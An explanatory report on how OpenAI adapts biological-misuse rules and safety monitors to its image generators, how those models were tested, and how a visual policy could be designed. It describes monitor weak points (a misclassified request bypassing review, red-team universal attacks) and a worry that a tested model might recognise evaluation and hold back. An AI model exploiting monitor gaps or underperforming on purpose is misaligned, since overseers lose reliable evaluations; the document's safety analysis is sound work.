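# Biological misuse rules for image generation and image editing

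## Text-based biological rules and how image generators work

In its *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026), OpenAI announced an image-specific variant of its biological risk policy for ChatGPT's new image generator. A separate safety model applies the variant to every input and output. OpenAI took this step after a bioweapons expert judged that a few test images might help a novice with a harmful task.

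The policy that OpenAI adapted was developed for text. These text-based biological rules govern which answers to biology questions a chatbot may give. OpenAI described them in some detail on 17 July 2025 in the *ChatGPT Agent System Card*. A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a model, covering its tests and safeguards. ChatGPT agent is a version of ChatGPT that browses websites, runs code and carries out research in many steps.

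### Dual use, novice uplift and High capability

Biology is hard to write rules for because so much of it is dual use, meaning that the same knowledge or help that serves legitimate research could also serve a weapon. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), OpenAI pointed out that a model able to reason over biological data or guide a laboratory experiment can speed up vaccine work, but could also help someone with little expertise recreate a biological threat. Limited access to laboratories and sensitive materials remains a barrier, though OpenAI does not consider it absolute.

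Novice uplift is the ability that a person with little training gains from a model beyond what other available sources would give them. So a model that repeats what a search engine would have found in a minute gives no uplift, even if the subject is alarming.

OpenAI tried to measure uplift from ChatGPT agent directly. It first tried the method on testers without a biosafety background, then had a vendor recruit contractors trained in technical fields other than biology. Each participant took two 60-minute quizzes of 10 to 15 long-answer questions, one with search engines but no language model and one with ChatGPT agent. Average scores were 44.7% without the agent and 50.5% with it on questions about a toxin, and 37.8% and 36.9% on questions about a bacterial agent. OpenAI had designed the study to detect a large effect (0.6 standard deviations) and found no sign of one, but smaller gains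 remain possible. Because participants used the product with its safeguards running, the scores reflect what a novice could get from the product and are little evidence of what the underlying model could have told them.

OpenAI had seven biosafety and biosecurity specialists each spend three to five hours with a "helpful-only" version of the model, which lacked the usual training to refuse. They saw the largest gains for graduate students and for researchers from neighbouring fields who already had laboratory experience. Less experienced users would still need practical skill and judgement, and the model made mistakes of detail that could set a semi-experienced person back by months. The specialists worried most about a novice with resources who keeps trying.

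High capability is a level in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's procedure for deciding which models could cause severe harm and what safeguards they need. In biology, a model reaches this level if it could give novices with basic relevant training meaningful help that enables them to create biological or chemical threats. OpenAI commits not to release such a model until it is confident that it has sufficiently reduced the risk.

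OpenAI sometimes treats a model as High even when testing has not shown that it passed the threshold. It did this with ChatGPT agent, while acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence of the capability. It reasoned that earlier models were already close to the threshold and each new one improved a little, so a series of small improvements could cross it without any single one looking decisive. OpenAI later followed this precedent when it set the safeguards for Images 2.0 "as if" the model were High.

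### The two threat pathways

The rules rest on a threat model, an account of who might misuse the system and how, which OpenAI refined with outside specialists in biosecurity, virology and computational biology. It has two main pathways:

- A novice uses the model to acquire or create a known biological threat and to deploy it. The High threshold refers to this pathway.
- An expert uses the model to create, modify and deploy a known biological threat. This lies outside the threshold, but specialists raised it during the threat modelling and OpenAI added safeguards against it before launch.

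Both pathways concern known threats. OpenAI looked at new ones separately, through scenarios designed by experts from the firm Signature Science. They found that the model could pull together published literature on modified and novel threats, but did not find significant uplift in designing a feasible one beyond what existing resources offer.

To turn pathways into rules, OpenAI and its advisers mapped the stages by which an attacker might acquire or modify a known respiratory virus, then looked for critical steps. A step is critical if failing at it would stop or severely delay an attacker, if it recurs across different types of attacker, and if AI would be central to completing it. A step is semi-critical if AI helps with it but some attackers could skip it. The mapping also suggested that an attacker would need to return to the model repeatedly over weeks or months, so OpenAI scans conversations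 and bans accounts as well as blocking single answers.

This threat model already included pictures, though mainly ones that users show to the system. OpenAI listed troubleshooting from text and images together among the kinds of help an attacker might seek. It also tested its models on 350 unpublished virology troubleshooting questions that combined text and images, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Every model in the comparison, including the older GPT-4o, scored above the average human baseline of 40%.

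### The three content classes

OpenAI derived a taxonomy of biological content from the threat model and used the taxonomy to train the model and to build the checks around it. The published part has three classes.

| Class | What it covers | Behaviour OpenAI trained |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | Help tied to real bioweapons work and unlikely to have a legitimate use, such as evading the screening of DNA orders or optimising an attack | Refuse every request |
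| High-risk dual use | Help that gives meaningful uplift in designing, modifying, propagating, stabilising or deploying a self-replicating biological agent, even where the purpose is a vaccine or therapy | Give no detailed, actionable assistance |
| Low-risk dual use | General explanations and overviews that would not directly enable laboratory work, computational research or the acquisition of materials | No separate rule published; the bar on actionable detail covers dual-use topics as a whole |

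Whether a dual-use answer is high-risk or low-risk depends on how much it would help someone do the work, not on topic alone. Two answers about the same virus can therefore fall into different classes. In practice, a general account of how the virus replicates is allowed, while a step-by-step laboratory procedure is not. OpenAI says that its default for the public is to provide high-level insight that supports expert understanding, while withholding enough detail to prevent misuse by novices.

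This also affects legitimate researchers. A vaccine developer who asks for help with a procedure may be refused like anyone else, and OpenAI accepts that it is more likely to refuse harmless questions than to answer harmful ones. To address this, OpenAI was building a trusted access program in July 2025 that would give vetted customers in fields such as biodefence detailed answers on dual-use topics. It would still block weaponization content for them.

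The published definition of the high-risk class covers self-replicating agents, but toxins do not replicate. OpenAI presents the three published classes as the most important parts of its taxonomy, so the unpublished parts may well cover toxins, and its own novice study included a toxin. This matters for images because the prompts OpenAI used to test Images 2.0 concerned "dangerous substances such as biotoxins". Anyone who applied the 2025 class definitions to images word for word could miss the material that prompted the image policy.

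### The two-tier text monitor

Training shapes what a model tends to answer, and it sometimes fails. OpenAI therefore placed a safety monitor around ChatGPT agent, with two tiers that work in sequence:

1. A fast topical classifier decides whether a piece of content has to do with biology. Content on other subjects goes no further.
2. A slower reasoning model receives the biology content, works out which class of the taxonomy a response belongs to, if any, and so decides whether the user may see it.

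The monitor covers all of the agent's traffic and runs at several points in each conversation turn. It scans the user's message, the agent's calls to outside tools, and the final answer.

Dividing the work this way is sensible because most conversations have nothing to do with biology, and a filter that uses little compute can spare them a longer review. But the second tier reviews only what the first tier sends it, so a biological request that the classifier misclassifies as something else never reaches the closer review. OpenAI tuned both tiers to catch as much as possible, even though this blocks some safe uses.

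Outside testers found the safeguards strong but imperfect. FAR.AI, a research organisation that works on AI safety, spent 40 hours testing them over two weeks and found three partial vulnerabilities, each of which got past only some layers of defence. It warned that the system relied heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use, which could be a single point of failure, but judged the agent more resistant than comparable models it had tested. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had privileged access to the policy text and the monitors' reasoning. Over four rounds, it identified seven universal attacks (methods that work across many requests) that also worked on early versions of the agent. OpenAI reports that it patched all seven.

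These details date from July 2025, and the current text rules may differ. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI again treated its reasoning model as High in biology and chemistry, and it introduced a newer form of safety training called safe-completions. By November 2026, OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page, an index of its system cards, also listed a GPT-6 Cyber card, an addendum on GPT-6.1 Terra and October updates for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. In the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, OpenAI still described its image rules as an adaptation of an existing biological policy and still compared the image monitor with its live text systems, but neither statement shows that the three classes or the two tiers are unchanged.

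### How an image generator works

OpenAI's earlier DALL·E generators were diffusion models, which start from random visual noise and remove it step by step until a picture that fits the description remains. In March 2025 the company replaced this design with an autoregressive generator inside the language model itself (OpenAI, *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card*, 2025). An autoregressive model builds its output piece by piece, with each piece depending on the request and on the pieces before it, much as a chatbot produces a sentence.

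The second half of that change matters more for biological rules, because a generator that shares a model with the chatbot can draw on the chatbot's knowledge. OpenAI advertised that the generator could "use everything it knows" in making images. A user who requests a labelled diagram no longer has to spell out the labels, because the model can supply them. OpenAI's system cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 do not describe the models' architecture, so they may differ from the 2025 design in some respects. However, OpenAI did list "significantly enhanced world knowledge" among the advances of Images 2.0.

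A user can give the generator text alone or text with one or more pictures. The model converts the text and any pictures into numbers that it processes together, so an instruction such as "put this object on that background" can refer to what the pictures contain. It then produces a new image.

Older image generators often produced shapes that only resembled words. Images 2.0 handles small text, diagrams and dense layouts far better, as Business Standard reported in *OpenAI releases ChatGPT Images 2.0 model for detailed, multi-image outputs*. The gains extend to Japanese, Korean, Chinese, Hindi and Bengali, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 is better at rendering non-Latin text*. A generated image, such as an infographic or annotated chart, can therefore hold a page's worth of readable text. A filter that inspects only a chatbot's typed answer will miss that text.

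To edit an image, the user uploads a photograph or reuses an earlier result and describes a change. The generator then draws a new version that keeps the rest as close to the original as it can. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) announced several new ways to do this. Users can draw a rough sketch as a guide, place comments on the part of an image they want altered, and make a series of edits in which earlier changes persist. Developers can have the model replace one element, including a passage of text, without changing the surrounding composition. Because the finished image combines content from the original picture and the instruction, it may not be predictable from either one alone.

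Images 2.6 can make short animations by drawing a sequence of frames, as Mediasat reported in *OpenAI’s new Images 2.6 model can create animated GIFs* (2026), and developers can set how much planning the model does before it draws. It can also keep reference images so that users don't have to upload them again, as ETV Bharat described in *Images 2.6* (2026).

Thinking mode, new with Images 2.0, adds a reasoning stage before image generation. Given a short request, the system works out what the image should contain, searches the web if it needs facts, plans the layout and then generates one picture or up to eight related ones. The search can supply information missing from the model's own knowledge, which ends in December 2025 according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws*. A short, ordinary prompt can therefore produce a detailed image containing researched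 facts that the user never supplied. However, OpenAI trained thinking mode with safe-completions, so it tends to respond to a harmful request with a safe picture instead of the one requested.

### Dates

- **June and July 2025:** OpenAI publishes its approach to biological safeguards on 18 June and the ChatGPT agent card, with the three text classes and the two-tier monitor, on 17 July.
- **21 April 2026:** OpenAI releases Images 2.0, with thinking mode, in *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.0* (2026); the system card of the same day announces the image-specific biological policy.
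- **8 September 2026:** OpenAI releases Images 2.5, with more precise editing, and puts usage at more than 3 billion images a week.
- **4 November 2026:** OpenAI releases Images 2.6, with animation and faster generation, in *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), and puts usage at 4 billion images a week.

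## Testing an image generator for biological risk

Before writing biological rules for an image generator, a developer needs to know whether the images could help anyone do harm. Since 2023, OpenAI has published three ways to test this, each used on a different generation of models.

### DALL·E 3: inaccurate pictures

OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports on red teaming, in which outside experts try to get harmful results out of a system before release. The testers tried to generate diagrams and visual instructions that might help someone produce, or learn how to acquire, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and they found "minimal risk".

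OpenAI attributed this to inaccurate pictures, refusals, and an attacker's need for materials and laboratory equipment, which export controls and licensing often make hard to obtain. Inaccuracy was apparently an important reason. The testers found errors in all three sciences they tried (chemistry, biology and physics), and OpenAI concluded that the model was "unfit and incapable for such uses". The card includes two scientifically inaccurate sample pictures, one of a munition and one of a molecule.

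A finding of this kind soon goes out of date because pictures become more accurate as models improve, even if no one decides to remove a safeguard. The difficulty of obtaining equipment, by contrast, doesn't depend on the model, and a developer can keep its refusals in place.

The test also measured the model and its safeguards together. Testers used both ChatGPT and the programming interface, which had different safeguards, and the examples in the card come from ChatGPT, where GPT-4 rewrote each request before passing it to the image model. If GPT-4 refused a request, that showed the product's safeguards had worked, but not what DALL·E 3 could have drawn.

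OpenAI described red teaming as an exploration of capabilities, not a comprehensive assessment. It gave no measured rate for weapons, though it did for some other risks. For example, it ran 500 synthetic prompts and reported the percentage of images that contained a public figure.

In March 2025 OpenAI launched the GPT-4o image generator, which could reliably put text into pictures. OpenAI noted that the model could render instructional diagrams, but said the launch had not triggered additional evaluations under its Preparedness Framework. The 2023 argument that inaccurate images limited the risk was therefore already weakening a year before the test that led to the image policy.

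### Images 2.0: an expert reviews infographics

OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for Images 2.0 briefly describes a test for biological risk. OpenAI wrote prompts meant to produce images, such as infographics, that could help a novice create dangerous substances such as biotoxins. A bioweapons expert reviewed the images and, in "limited cases", found them accurate enough that they might help a novice with harmful tasks.

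This method assesses the finished picture, which is what a user would get. It suits infographics, whose meaning depends on how words, drawings and layout fit together, so someone who read only the text could miss part of it.

The expert may have been less able to judge uplift. A specialist can tell whether a picture is correct and shows an important step. Predicting whether it would help a beginner is harder, because specialists fill in missing details from experience, perhaps without noticing. OpenAI also reports no comparison with a search engine or a textbook. The test gives decent evidence that some images were accurate, but OpenAI's claim that they would "potentially" help a novice rests on one expert's judgement.

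OpenAI also does not say whether the images came from standard mode or thinking mode, though it separates the two in its general safety tests. Thinking mode could raise or lower the risk, because its web research should make images more accurate while its safe-completions training should make harmful ones less common.

### Images 2.5: answering questions inside a picture

In September 2026 OpenAI reported a different kind of test for Images 2.5, which comes as two models called Sunburst and Flare. It took capability evaluations designed for language models and had the image models answer them in pictures:

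1. The tester gives the image model a task from an existing text evaluation.
2. The model must generate an image that contains a visible scratchpad, with its working, and a final answer.
3. The tester grades only the final answer shown in the image, using the evaluation's original criteria.

Neither model crossed the High threshold for biology.

The scratchpad is meant to keep the test from underestimating the image model. Language models usually do better on hard questions when they write out intermediate steps, but it is uncertain whether a drawn scratchpad helps in the same way. A generator that produces its image piece by piece could use the working when it reaches the answer, provided it draws the working first. One that forms the whole picture at once might gain little, and outsiders can't tell which kind Images 2.5 is.

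OpenAI does not name the evaluations, but the biological tests in its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), published in October for a life-sciences model, may have been among them. They include open-ended questions about laboratory protocols, a troubleshooting benchmark, a test of biorisk knowledge and multiple-answer questions on virology. Multiple-answer questions fit into a picture more easily than long written answers do. If OpenAI chose evaluations because they were easy to show in a picture, the results would be weaker evidence of whether the models can lay out a detailed procedure.

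### Images 2.6: no reported biological result

OpenAI published a system card for Images 2.6 in November 2026 and lists the card as covering capabilities, safety evaluations, safeguards and image provenance. The most detailed news account, Arab 48's *ChatGPT gets new tools for creating and editing animated images* (2026), summarises the general safety results but does not mention biology. On 3,077 prompts designed to provoke violations of any kind, the safeguards failed to stop a violating image in 1.72% of cases for the new Sunburst and 2.14% for the new Flare. The overall differences from version 2.5 were not statistically significant.

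These figures measure how often the whole system lets through a forbidden picture, across all subjects, so they can't replace a biological assessment. A model could do well on this measure and still contain a great deal of dangerous biological knowledge. Applying the Images 2.5 result to 2.6 without a new test would be a mistake.

Testers of the new version also have animations to examine. According to Arab 48, OpenAI acknowledged that an animation can break the rules through its motion or the order of its frames even if each frame looks harmless, and that such violations remain hard to detect. OpenAI was discussing animations in general, but the point plausibly applies to biology, because a procedure is a sequence of steps. An expert who reviewed only still images would not find out whether an animation explains a procedure better than still images do.

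### Why the Images 2.0 and 2.5 results are compatible

OpenAI's biological risk tests in April and September measured different things, so the risk it reported in April doesn't conflict with the more reassuring result for a newer model in September. OpenAI never claimed that Images 2.0 had crossed the High threshold. It said that a few of the model's pictures might help a novice and that it would set safeguards "as if" the model were High. A model can produce a few accurate and worrying infographics but do too poorly across a set of biology questions to count as High.

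The infographic test measures whether the generator can produce a harmful picture at all. Producing one may take little reasoning if the model is arranging facts it already has. The question test measures how well the model answers biological problems, some of which may need several steps of inference, and uses the picture only to display the answer. A clear diagram would earn no credit, and a correct answer might lose marks if the model misspelled it.

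The newer models are probably better at what worried the expert. In the Images 2.5 card, OpenAI lists improved "infographic accuracy and layout" among the advances but reports no repeat of the infographic test. The September result therefore does not show that the problem found in April had gone away.

Both methods can mislead in either direction.

Infographic review overstates risk when the expert treats accuracy as usefulness, or when the same facts are a short search away. The share of pictures that are accurate also matters, not just whether a few are. If one picture in twenty is correct and the other nineteen look just as convincing, only an expert can pick out the correct one, and a novice might follow a wrong one. The method understates risk if the prompts miss the subjects where the model is strong, or if the reviewer sees only single pictures and never a series of edits. Relying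 on one expert can also understate risk, because someone who knows toxins well could miss a significant detail about a virus.

When a model has to answer test questions in an image, the most obvious risk is that its score will understate what it knows. It has to reason and draw legible text at once, in limited space, and a drawing failure looks the same as a lack of knowledge. A model might also recognise that it is being tested and hold back. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, raises this worry about the biological scores of OpenAI's newest text models, and OpenAI reports no check for it in the Images 2.5 card. The score can also overstate what the model knows. Grading only the final answer gives credit for lucky guesses, and if a language model works out the answer before the image model starts drawing, the score partly reflects the language model's ability.

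One advantage of the question test over an expert's review of infographics is that it reuses existing questions and grading criteria, so a developer can compare an image model with text models on the same scale. A developer with the resources should run both tests on the same model, because a model that scores low on the questions could still produce a dangerous diagram.

### What OpenAI left unpublished

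Readers outside the company have little to go on if they want to check any of these results.

| Model tested | Prompts or questions | Human reviewers | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | Number unpublished | 16 testers thanked by name for work on all subjects; no number for weapons | None |
| Images 2.0 | Number unpublished | One bioweapons expert | None; harmful images in "limited cases" |
| Images 2.5 | Number and names of evaluations unpublished | None mentioned | None; both models below High |

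There is good reason to keep the prompts and the worrying pictures secret, because they would show attackers where the model is strongest. The reason for keeping the number of prompts secret is less clear. In the same card that covers the infographic test, OpenAI reports that its general safety test produced 3,112 images in standard mode, each graded by the consensus of ten automated judgements.

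Readers can't tell how common the "limited cases" were without knowing the total number of pictures. Three worrying pictures could be 10% of 30 or 0.1% of 3,000.

The total matters even more when a test finds nothing. Suppose that an expert rates 100 images and judges none of them harmful. It is tempting to conclude that the model doesn't produce harmful images, but a rare failure could easily be absent from a sample of 100. To find out how common it could still be, let *p* be the true share of harmful images. The chance of drawing *n* images in a row without a harmful one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

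(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 100 images, this gives 2.95%, and for 300 images, 0.99%. Dividing three by the number of images gives approximately the same results, 3% and 1%. So an expert who has rated 100 images without finding a harmful one can rule out a rate of 5%, but not a rate of 2%.

Even this bound relies on conditions that a real test may not meet. The bound holds only if the expert spots every harmful image. If the expert would miss half of them, the bound for 100 images doubles to about 6%. The images must also be independent draws, and ten versions of each of ten prompts would test a much narrower range of requests than 100 separate prompts. Lastly, the bound applies only to requests like those in the test, so even a thousand clean results would give no evidence about a type of diagram that the testers never thought of.

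Even a small rate of harmful outputs matters on a service that produces 4 billion images a week. If, for illustration, one request in a million sought the kind of picture the testers had in mind, that would be 4,000 requests a week, and a 1% rate would yield 40 harmful pictures before any safeguards were applied. A user can also try repeatedly. At 1% per attempt, and if the attempts are independent, someone who makes 100 of them has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful picture, although a novice may not recognise which one it is.

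### From an accurate image to a capable novice

The infographic test assumes that accurate information can make a novice more capable. The best available check on this assumption tested text-based help rather than images. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomized trial in a real laboratory. They assigned 153 novices to use either language models and the internet or the internet alone. The participants attempted hands-on tasks that together modelled a virology workflow.

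Only 5.2% of the group with language models and 6.6% of the group without them completed the core tasks, a difference well within chance. The models of the time did well on written biology tests, so this result is a strong warning against inferring laboratory success from a model's correct answers. A beginner with accurate instructions can still fail for lack of manual skill, or fail to notice when something has gone wrong.

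The models may still have helped, however. The group with access to them did better on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. When the researchers pooled the tasks in a later analysis, they estimated that a novice with a model was about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data fit anything from a moderate decrease in success to a large increase. Because only four or five people in each group completed the workflow, the trial could have missed a meaningful effect on completion.

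It is unclear how much of this applies to pictures. A diagram might help where written instructions fail, by showing a beginner what an arrangement should look like, or it might add little, since a still picture can't correct someone's technique. The trial used language models from mid-2025, and later models are considerably stronger. Its tasks concerned virology, whereas OpenAI's example for the Images 2.0 prompts is biotoxins.

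On balance, the trial makes the expert's finding weaker evidence of uplift. It suggests that an infographic must be "accurate enough to help" to provide uplift, but that this accuracy is not sufficient. A better test would give novices a harmless task of similar difficulty, provide one group with generated images and the other with ordinary search results, and compare how many in each group succeed. In June 2025 OpenAI said that it was investing in laboratory studies of novices on harmless stand-in tasks, but neither the Images 2.0 card nor the 2.5 card reports such a study using images.

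### Why OpenAI applied High-level safeguards anyway

OpenAI kept the biological safeguards for Images 2.5 even though both models scored below High, and called this a precautionary approach, as it had with ChatGPT agent. It had made the general argument in June 2025, writing that it did not think it acceptable to "wait and see whether a bio threat event occurs" before settling on safeguards. Wrongly treating a model as safe could contribute to deaths, while wrongly treating it as dangerous blocks some harmless pictures and can be corrected later by relaxing the rules.

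That argument is persuasive only if there is some reason to suspect danger, since otherwise it would justify the strictest safeguards for every product. For Images 2.0, OpenAI set cyber risk aside, reasoning that an image model can't create and execute code in a way that would scale up attacks. For Images 2.5, OpenAI did test cyber risk, using the same method as for biology, and neither model crossed the High threshold in either field. Yet according to the card, only biology gets precautionary High treatment. Because the verdict was the same in both fields, the most likely explanation is the infographic finding from April, which has no counterpart in cybersecurity, together with the greater severity of a biological attack.

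The text models used alongside the generator are another reason for biological rules on images, although OpenAI's image cards do not mention it. thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol meet the High threshold for biological and chemical capabilities. Their written answers are therefore subject to strict rules. If the same service had no biological rules for images, a user who was refused a written procedure could ask for it as a chart. An image model weak at biology could still draw the chart if a stronger model supplied the content.

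The main objection is that OpenAI has not said what test result would persuade it to drop the safeguards from an image model, and the Images 2.5 result was evidently not enough. Meanwhile, teachers, students and researchers may be unable to get ordinary scientific figures if the system blocks harmless pictures. This objection would be serious for a stand-alone generator with consistently low scores. It is weaker for a generator inside ChatGPT, where the rules also stop people from using pictures to get around the text policy. But that reason justifies image rules only as strict as the text policy, so it doesn't support blocking a picture whose content the chatbot would freely explain in words.

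## Writing biological rules for generated images

The obvious standard is that a generated picture may show only what the chatbot would say in words. This is hard to apply because the text rules describe written answers, and a picture can give the same help in other forms. OpenAI has not published the wording of the image-specific version of its rules, so outsiders writing such a policy have to start from the published text classes and work out where they fail for images.

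A general rule against weapons instructions leaves ambiguous biological images unresolved. In March 2025, OpenAI warned that its GPT-4o image generator could, without safety controls, "provide schematics and instructions for making weapons", and it aimed to block images with advice or instructions about weapons. This rule settles obvious cases, but it gives no guidance on an accurate diagram of a laboratory procedure that could serve either a vaccine project or a weapon and mentions neither.

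### What text rules miss in a picture

Some infographics contain written instructions. The file stores the words as pixels, so a text filter can't read them until another program converts them to text. This is the easiest problem to fix because only the format differs from ordinary text.

Layout is harder to write rules for, because the arrows and positions in a flow chart show the order of the steps and which items belong together. The words on a chart about brewing coffee might be "beans, water, filter, cup, four minutes". The arrows turn them into instructions, so a rule that covers only step-by-step text would miss the chart.

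A drawing of equipment may need no words to show which parts connect, which way up each one goes and how large they are relative to each other. Describing an aquarium filter in prose would take a long paragraph, which would probably leave something out. The drawing also shows only the finished arrangement, not a sequence of steps, so a rule about procedures would not cover it.

Pictures can also show what a successful result looks like. Laboratory workers judge some results by colour or texture, which can be hard to describe in words. A pair of pictures marked "right" and "wrong" is therefore a kind of troubleshooting advice. OpenAI considers both troubleshooting of laboratory work and detailed step-by-step instructions risky in the wrong hands. A visual policy should treat such comparisons like written troubleshooting advice, even if they contain hardly any text.

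Rules written for text can also be too strict for pictures. A writer can mention a flask without describing it, but an image generator has to give it a shape, size and colour, whether or not they matter. Detail usually makes a written answer more helpful, but much of the detail in a picture is decoration. A monitor that counted instruments, labels and hazard symbols would flag a cartoon of a mad scientist.

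### How much a picture can teach

These differences matter for safety only if seeing something helps a beginner to do it. The most relevant research concerns tacit knowledge, which Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris (2014), in *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, describe as skills that people cannot readily write down and that they learn by doing or by example. They argue that debates about bioterrorism tend to overlook it. Following Harry Collins and later work by Revill and Jefferson, they distinguish three kinds, and a picture could convey them to very different degrees:

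- Weak tacit knowledge is what someone could write down but hasn't, because they are unable or unwilling or because it is impractical. A picture could convey a good deal of this, such as the normal appearance of a sample.
- Somatic tacit knowledge is what the body can do, and a learner has to practise it. An animation can show a movement but not how it feels.
- Collective tacit knowledge develops when experts from different disciplines work together. No diagram can replace the team.

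So pictures would mainly add weak tacit knowledge, and words already convey some of that. OpenAI tested ChatGPT agent and other models on unpublished multiple-choice questions about tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. The questions were meant to be obscure to anyone outside the field or without hands-on experience. Every model scored above 63%, the score of a PhD expert at the 80th percentile, but none scored above the experts' consensus score of 80%. But choosing the right written answer is easier than drawing something accurately, so an image generator might fail to show what a text model can recognise.

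Jefferson and colleagues support their argument with close studies of student teams in iGEM, an annual competition in which undergraduates engineer biological systems. The teams typically had considerable guidance from senior academics, yet the two teams in one study had to repeat many failed experiments. A student in another study gave up laboratory work after a few weeks because the project left too little time to learn the basics. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* similarly argues that people can't acquire laboratory skills just by reading journal articles. Both works show the limits of published information, but neither tested a tool that redraws a confusing step on request.

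In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, both groups of novices could watch YouTube, and both rated it the most helpful resource, above any single language model. This suggests that beginners value being shown what to do. But because both groups had YouTube, the trial can't show how much the videos improved anyone's work. Growing cells was the only task with enough successes to analyse, and there the researchers found no sign that the benefit of language models depended on how much people searched YouTube.

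About 60% of the group with language models uploaded images for the models to analyse. The number of images a person uploaded did not predict success on the cell-growing task, although the estimate was imprecise. In a separate DNA assembly task, the models often recommended incorrect sequences and materials, errors that better presentation would not have fixed.

The trial did not compare an illustrated protocol with the same protocol in words, which would be the most useful comparison for a visual policy. Popular videos are also only a rough guide to what a generator can offer. Artlist (2026), a platform that offers OpenAI's image models, limits Images 2.6 animations to between 2 and 12 frames of up to 400 pixels, whereas a film of a real person's hands can show far more.

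On this evidence, a picture probably adds to written instructions by showing how things are arranged and what they look like, but probably adds little where the obstacle is manual skill. This is a reason to treat an operational diagram at least as strictly as the equivalent text, but not to block realistic laboratory scenes in general.

### The case for turning pictures into text

A developer could avoid writing a visual policy altogether by converting each picture into words:

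1. Software reads any lettering in the picture.
2. A model writes a caption that describes everything else.
3. The existing text monitor judges the lettering and the caption together.

With a single policy for text and images, the same content is more likely to get the same verdict whether the user asks for a paragraph or a chart. The developer can reuse examples that biology experts have already labelled, and a change to the rules takes effect everywhere at once. If images have a separate policy, the two can diverge over time, so that the chatbot explains something in words but refuses to draw it.

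The method also suits infographics like those OpenAI tested in April, because much of their content is usually text. Transcription would catch a written procedure on a poster, a table of quantities or a page of dense notes. A good caption would add the image's subject, objects and general purpose.

OpenAI already uses descriptions in this way for video. According to its *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), OpenAI runs frames from each generated video, a text description of the scene and a transcript of the audio through its safety models. The card reports results only for the whole system, so it doesn't show how much the descriptions contribute, and none of the published categories is biological. OpenAI also checks the frames themselves, so it evidently did not consider the descriptions sufficient.

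Captions summarise, so they can omit important details. "Laboratory equipment connected by tubes" may accurately describe a drawing but leave out everything that would help someone build the equipment. Asking for a longer caption doesn't solve this. To include the connections that matter, the captioning model needs instructions about dangerous visual content, and those instructions are themselves a visual policy.

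Captions can also introduce errors. A misread digit might make a harmful quantity look harmless, or the reverse. A captioning model trained on the subject might describe what a diagram should show instead of what it does show. A garbled diagram would then get a scientifically correct and alarming caption, and the monitor would block an image that is no use to anyone.

OpenAI chose a safety monitor that can examine images directly. Such a model may do something like reading and captioning internally, so this approach is closer than it seems to reading and captioning the image in separate steps. It matters more whether the monitor's instructions cover arrows, equipment and visual cues.

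The better design uses both transcription and visual rules. Transcription should set the minimum, so that words the text rules would block are also blocked in a picture. Visual rules should cover what the transcript leaves out. They should use the same standard of harm as the text policy and add only guidance and examples on how pictures convey harm. Some more pictures would be wrongly blocked, since each would have to pass two checks.

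Transcription works best on SVG files, which Mediasat lists among the new export formats of Images 2.6. An ordinary image file stores the colour of each dot, while an SVG file is text that lists shapes and lines with their coordinates and can store lettering as ordinary characters. A program can then read a label exactly instead of estimating its letters from the dots, and it can use the coordinates to work out which label an arrow points to.

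But software can also save lettering as outlines, in which case the file contains curves and no words. A developer has to find out which kind its exporter produces. Several hundred curves may also form a flask without the word "flask" appearing anywhere in the file. The monitor should therefore check both the file's text and the picture that the user will see.

### Judging sets and animations as a whole

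A monitor usually judges a written answer as one item. With pictures, someone has to decide what counts as one item, and the choice can change the verdict. heise online's *ChatGPT gets new image AI that thinks along and researches the web* describes how the images in a thinking-mode series build on one another. Eight pictures that each show one unremarkable step may together form a detailed procedure. A monitor that examines them separately could put each one in the low-risk class even though the series belongs in the high-risk class.

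The sensible rule is to judge together whatever the user receives together:

- **A picture with several panels:** judge the whole picture, including the order in which a reader would follow the panels.
- **A set from one request:** judge each picture alone and then the set in order. If the set as a whole breaks the rules, withhold all of it, because removing one picture could leave most of the procedure intact.
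- **An animated GIF:** judge all the frames in order, as well as any single frame that would break the rules alone.
- **An SVG file:** judge the drawing as it appears on screen, along with the text in the file.

Animations are easier to handle than they might seem. According to Mediasat, Images 2.6 first draws all the frames in a single image, called a sprite sheet. A monitor could examine these frames in order. There are at most 12, so it can look at every one, which would take a lot of computation for a long video. It still has to infer the movement between frames, which may be partly why OpenAI says that violations spread across an animation are hard to detect.

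ETV Bharat reports that users can also edit individual frames. After such an edit, the monitor should judge the whole animation again, because one new frame can change what the sequence explains. Finance.ua's *OpenAI оновила генератор зображень* adds that ChatGPT can't yet edit GIFs that users upload, so for now it edits only animations it generated.

If images are judged as a group, a lecturer who requests eight slides could lose all of them because of one, and a monitor that looks for a procedure across several pictures will sometimes find one that isn't there. Judging each image alone is still worse for biology, where much of the danger lies in the sequence of steps. A live check can't wait for pictures made days apart, so they belong in offline review.

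### A reconstructed decision table

The table below is a reconstruction that applies the three text classes OpenAI published in 2025 to harmless or abstract examples. OpenAI's actual variant may draw the lines elsewhere. The decisions depend on three questions.

**Is the picture operational?** A picture is operational if someone could act on it because it shows what to do, in what order or with what equipment setup. This question should matter most, since the text policy also depends on whether the detail is actionable.

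A picture is specific if it ties the work to a particular agent or gives the conditions for that agent. A picture that shows how to label a tube is general because it applies to any laboratory.

The expert who reviewed Images 2.0 was worried about accuracy, but accuracy is an awkward basis for a blocking rule. The monitor would have to determine whether each picture was correct, and if the system withheld only accurate pictures, users could infer from each block that the picture was correct. It is safer to withhold operational pictures even if they seem wrong, and to use accuracy to decide how urgently a person should review a case.

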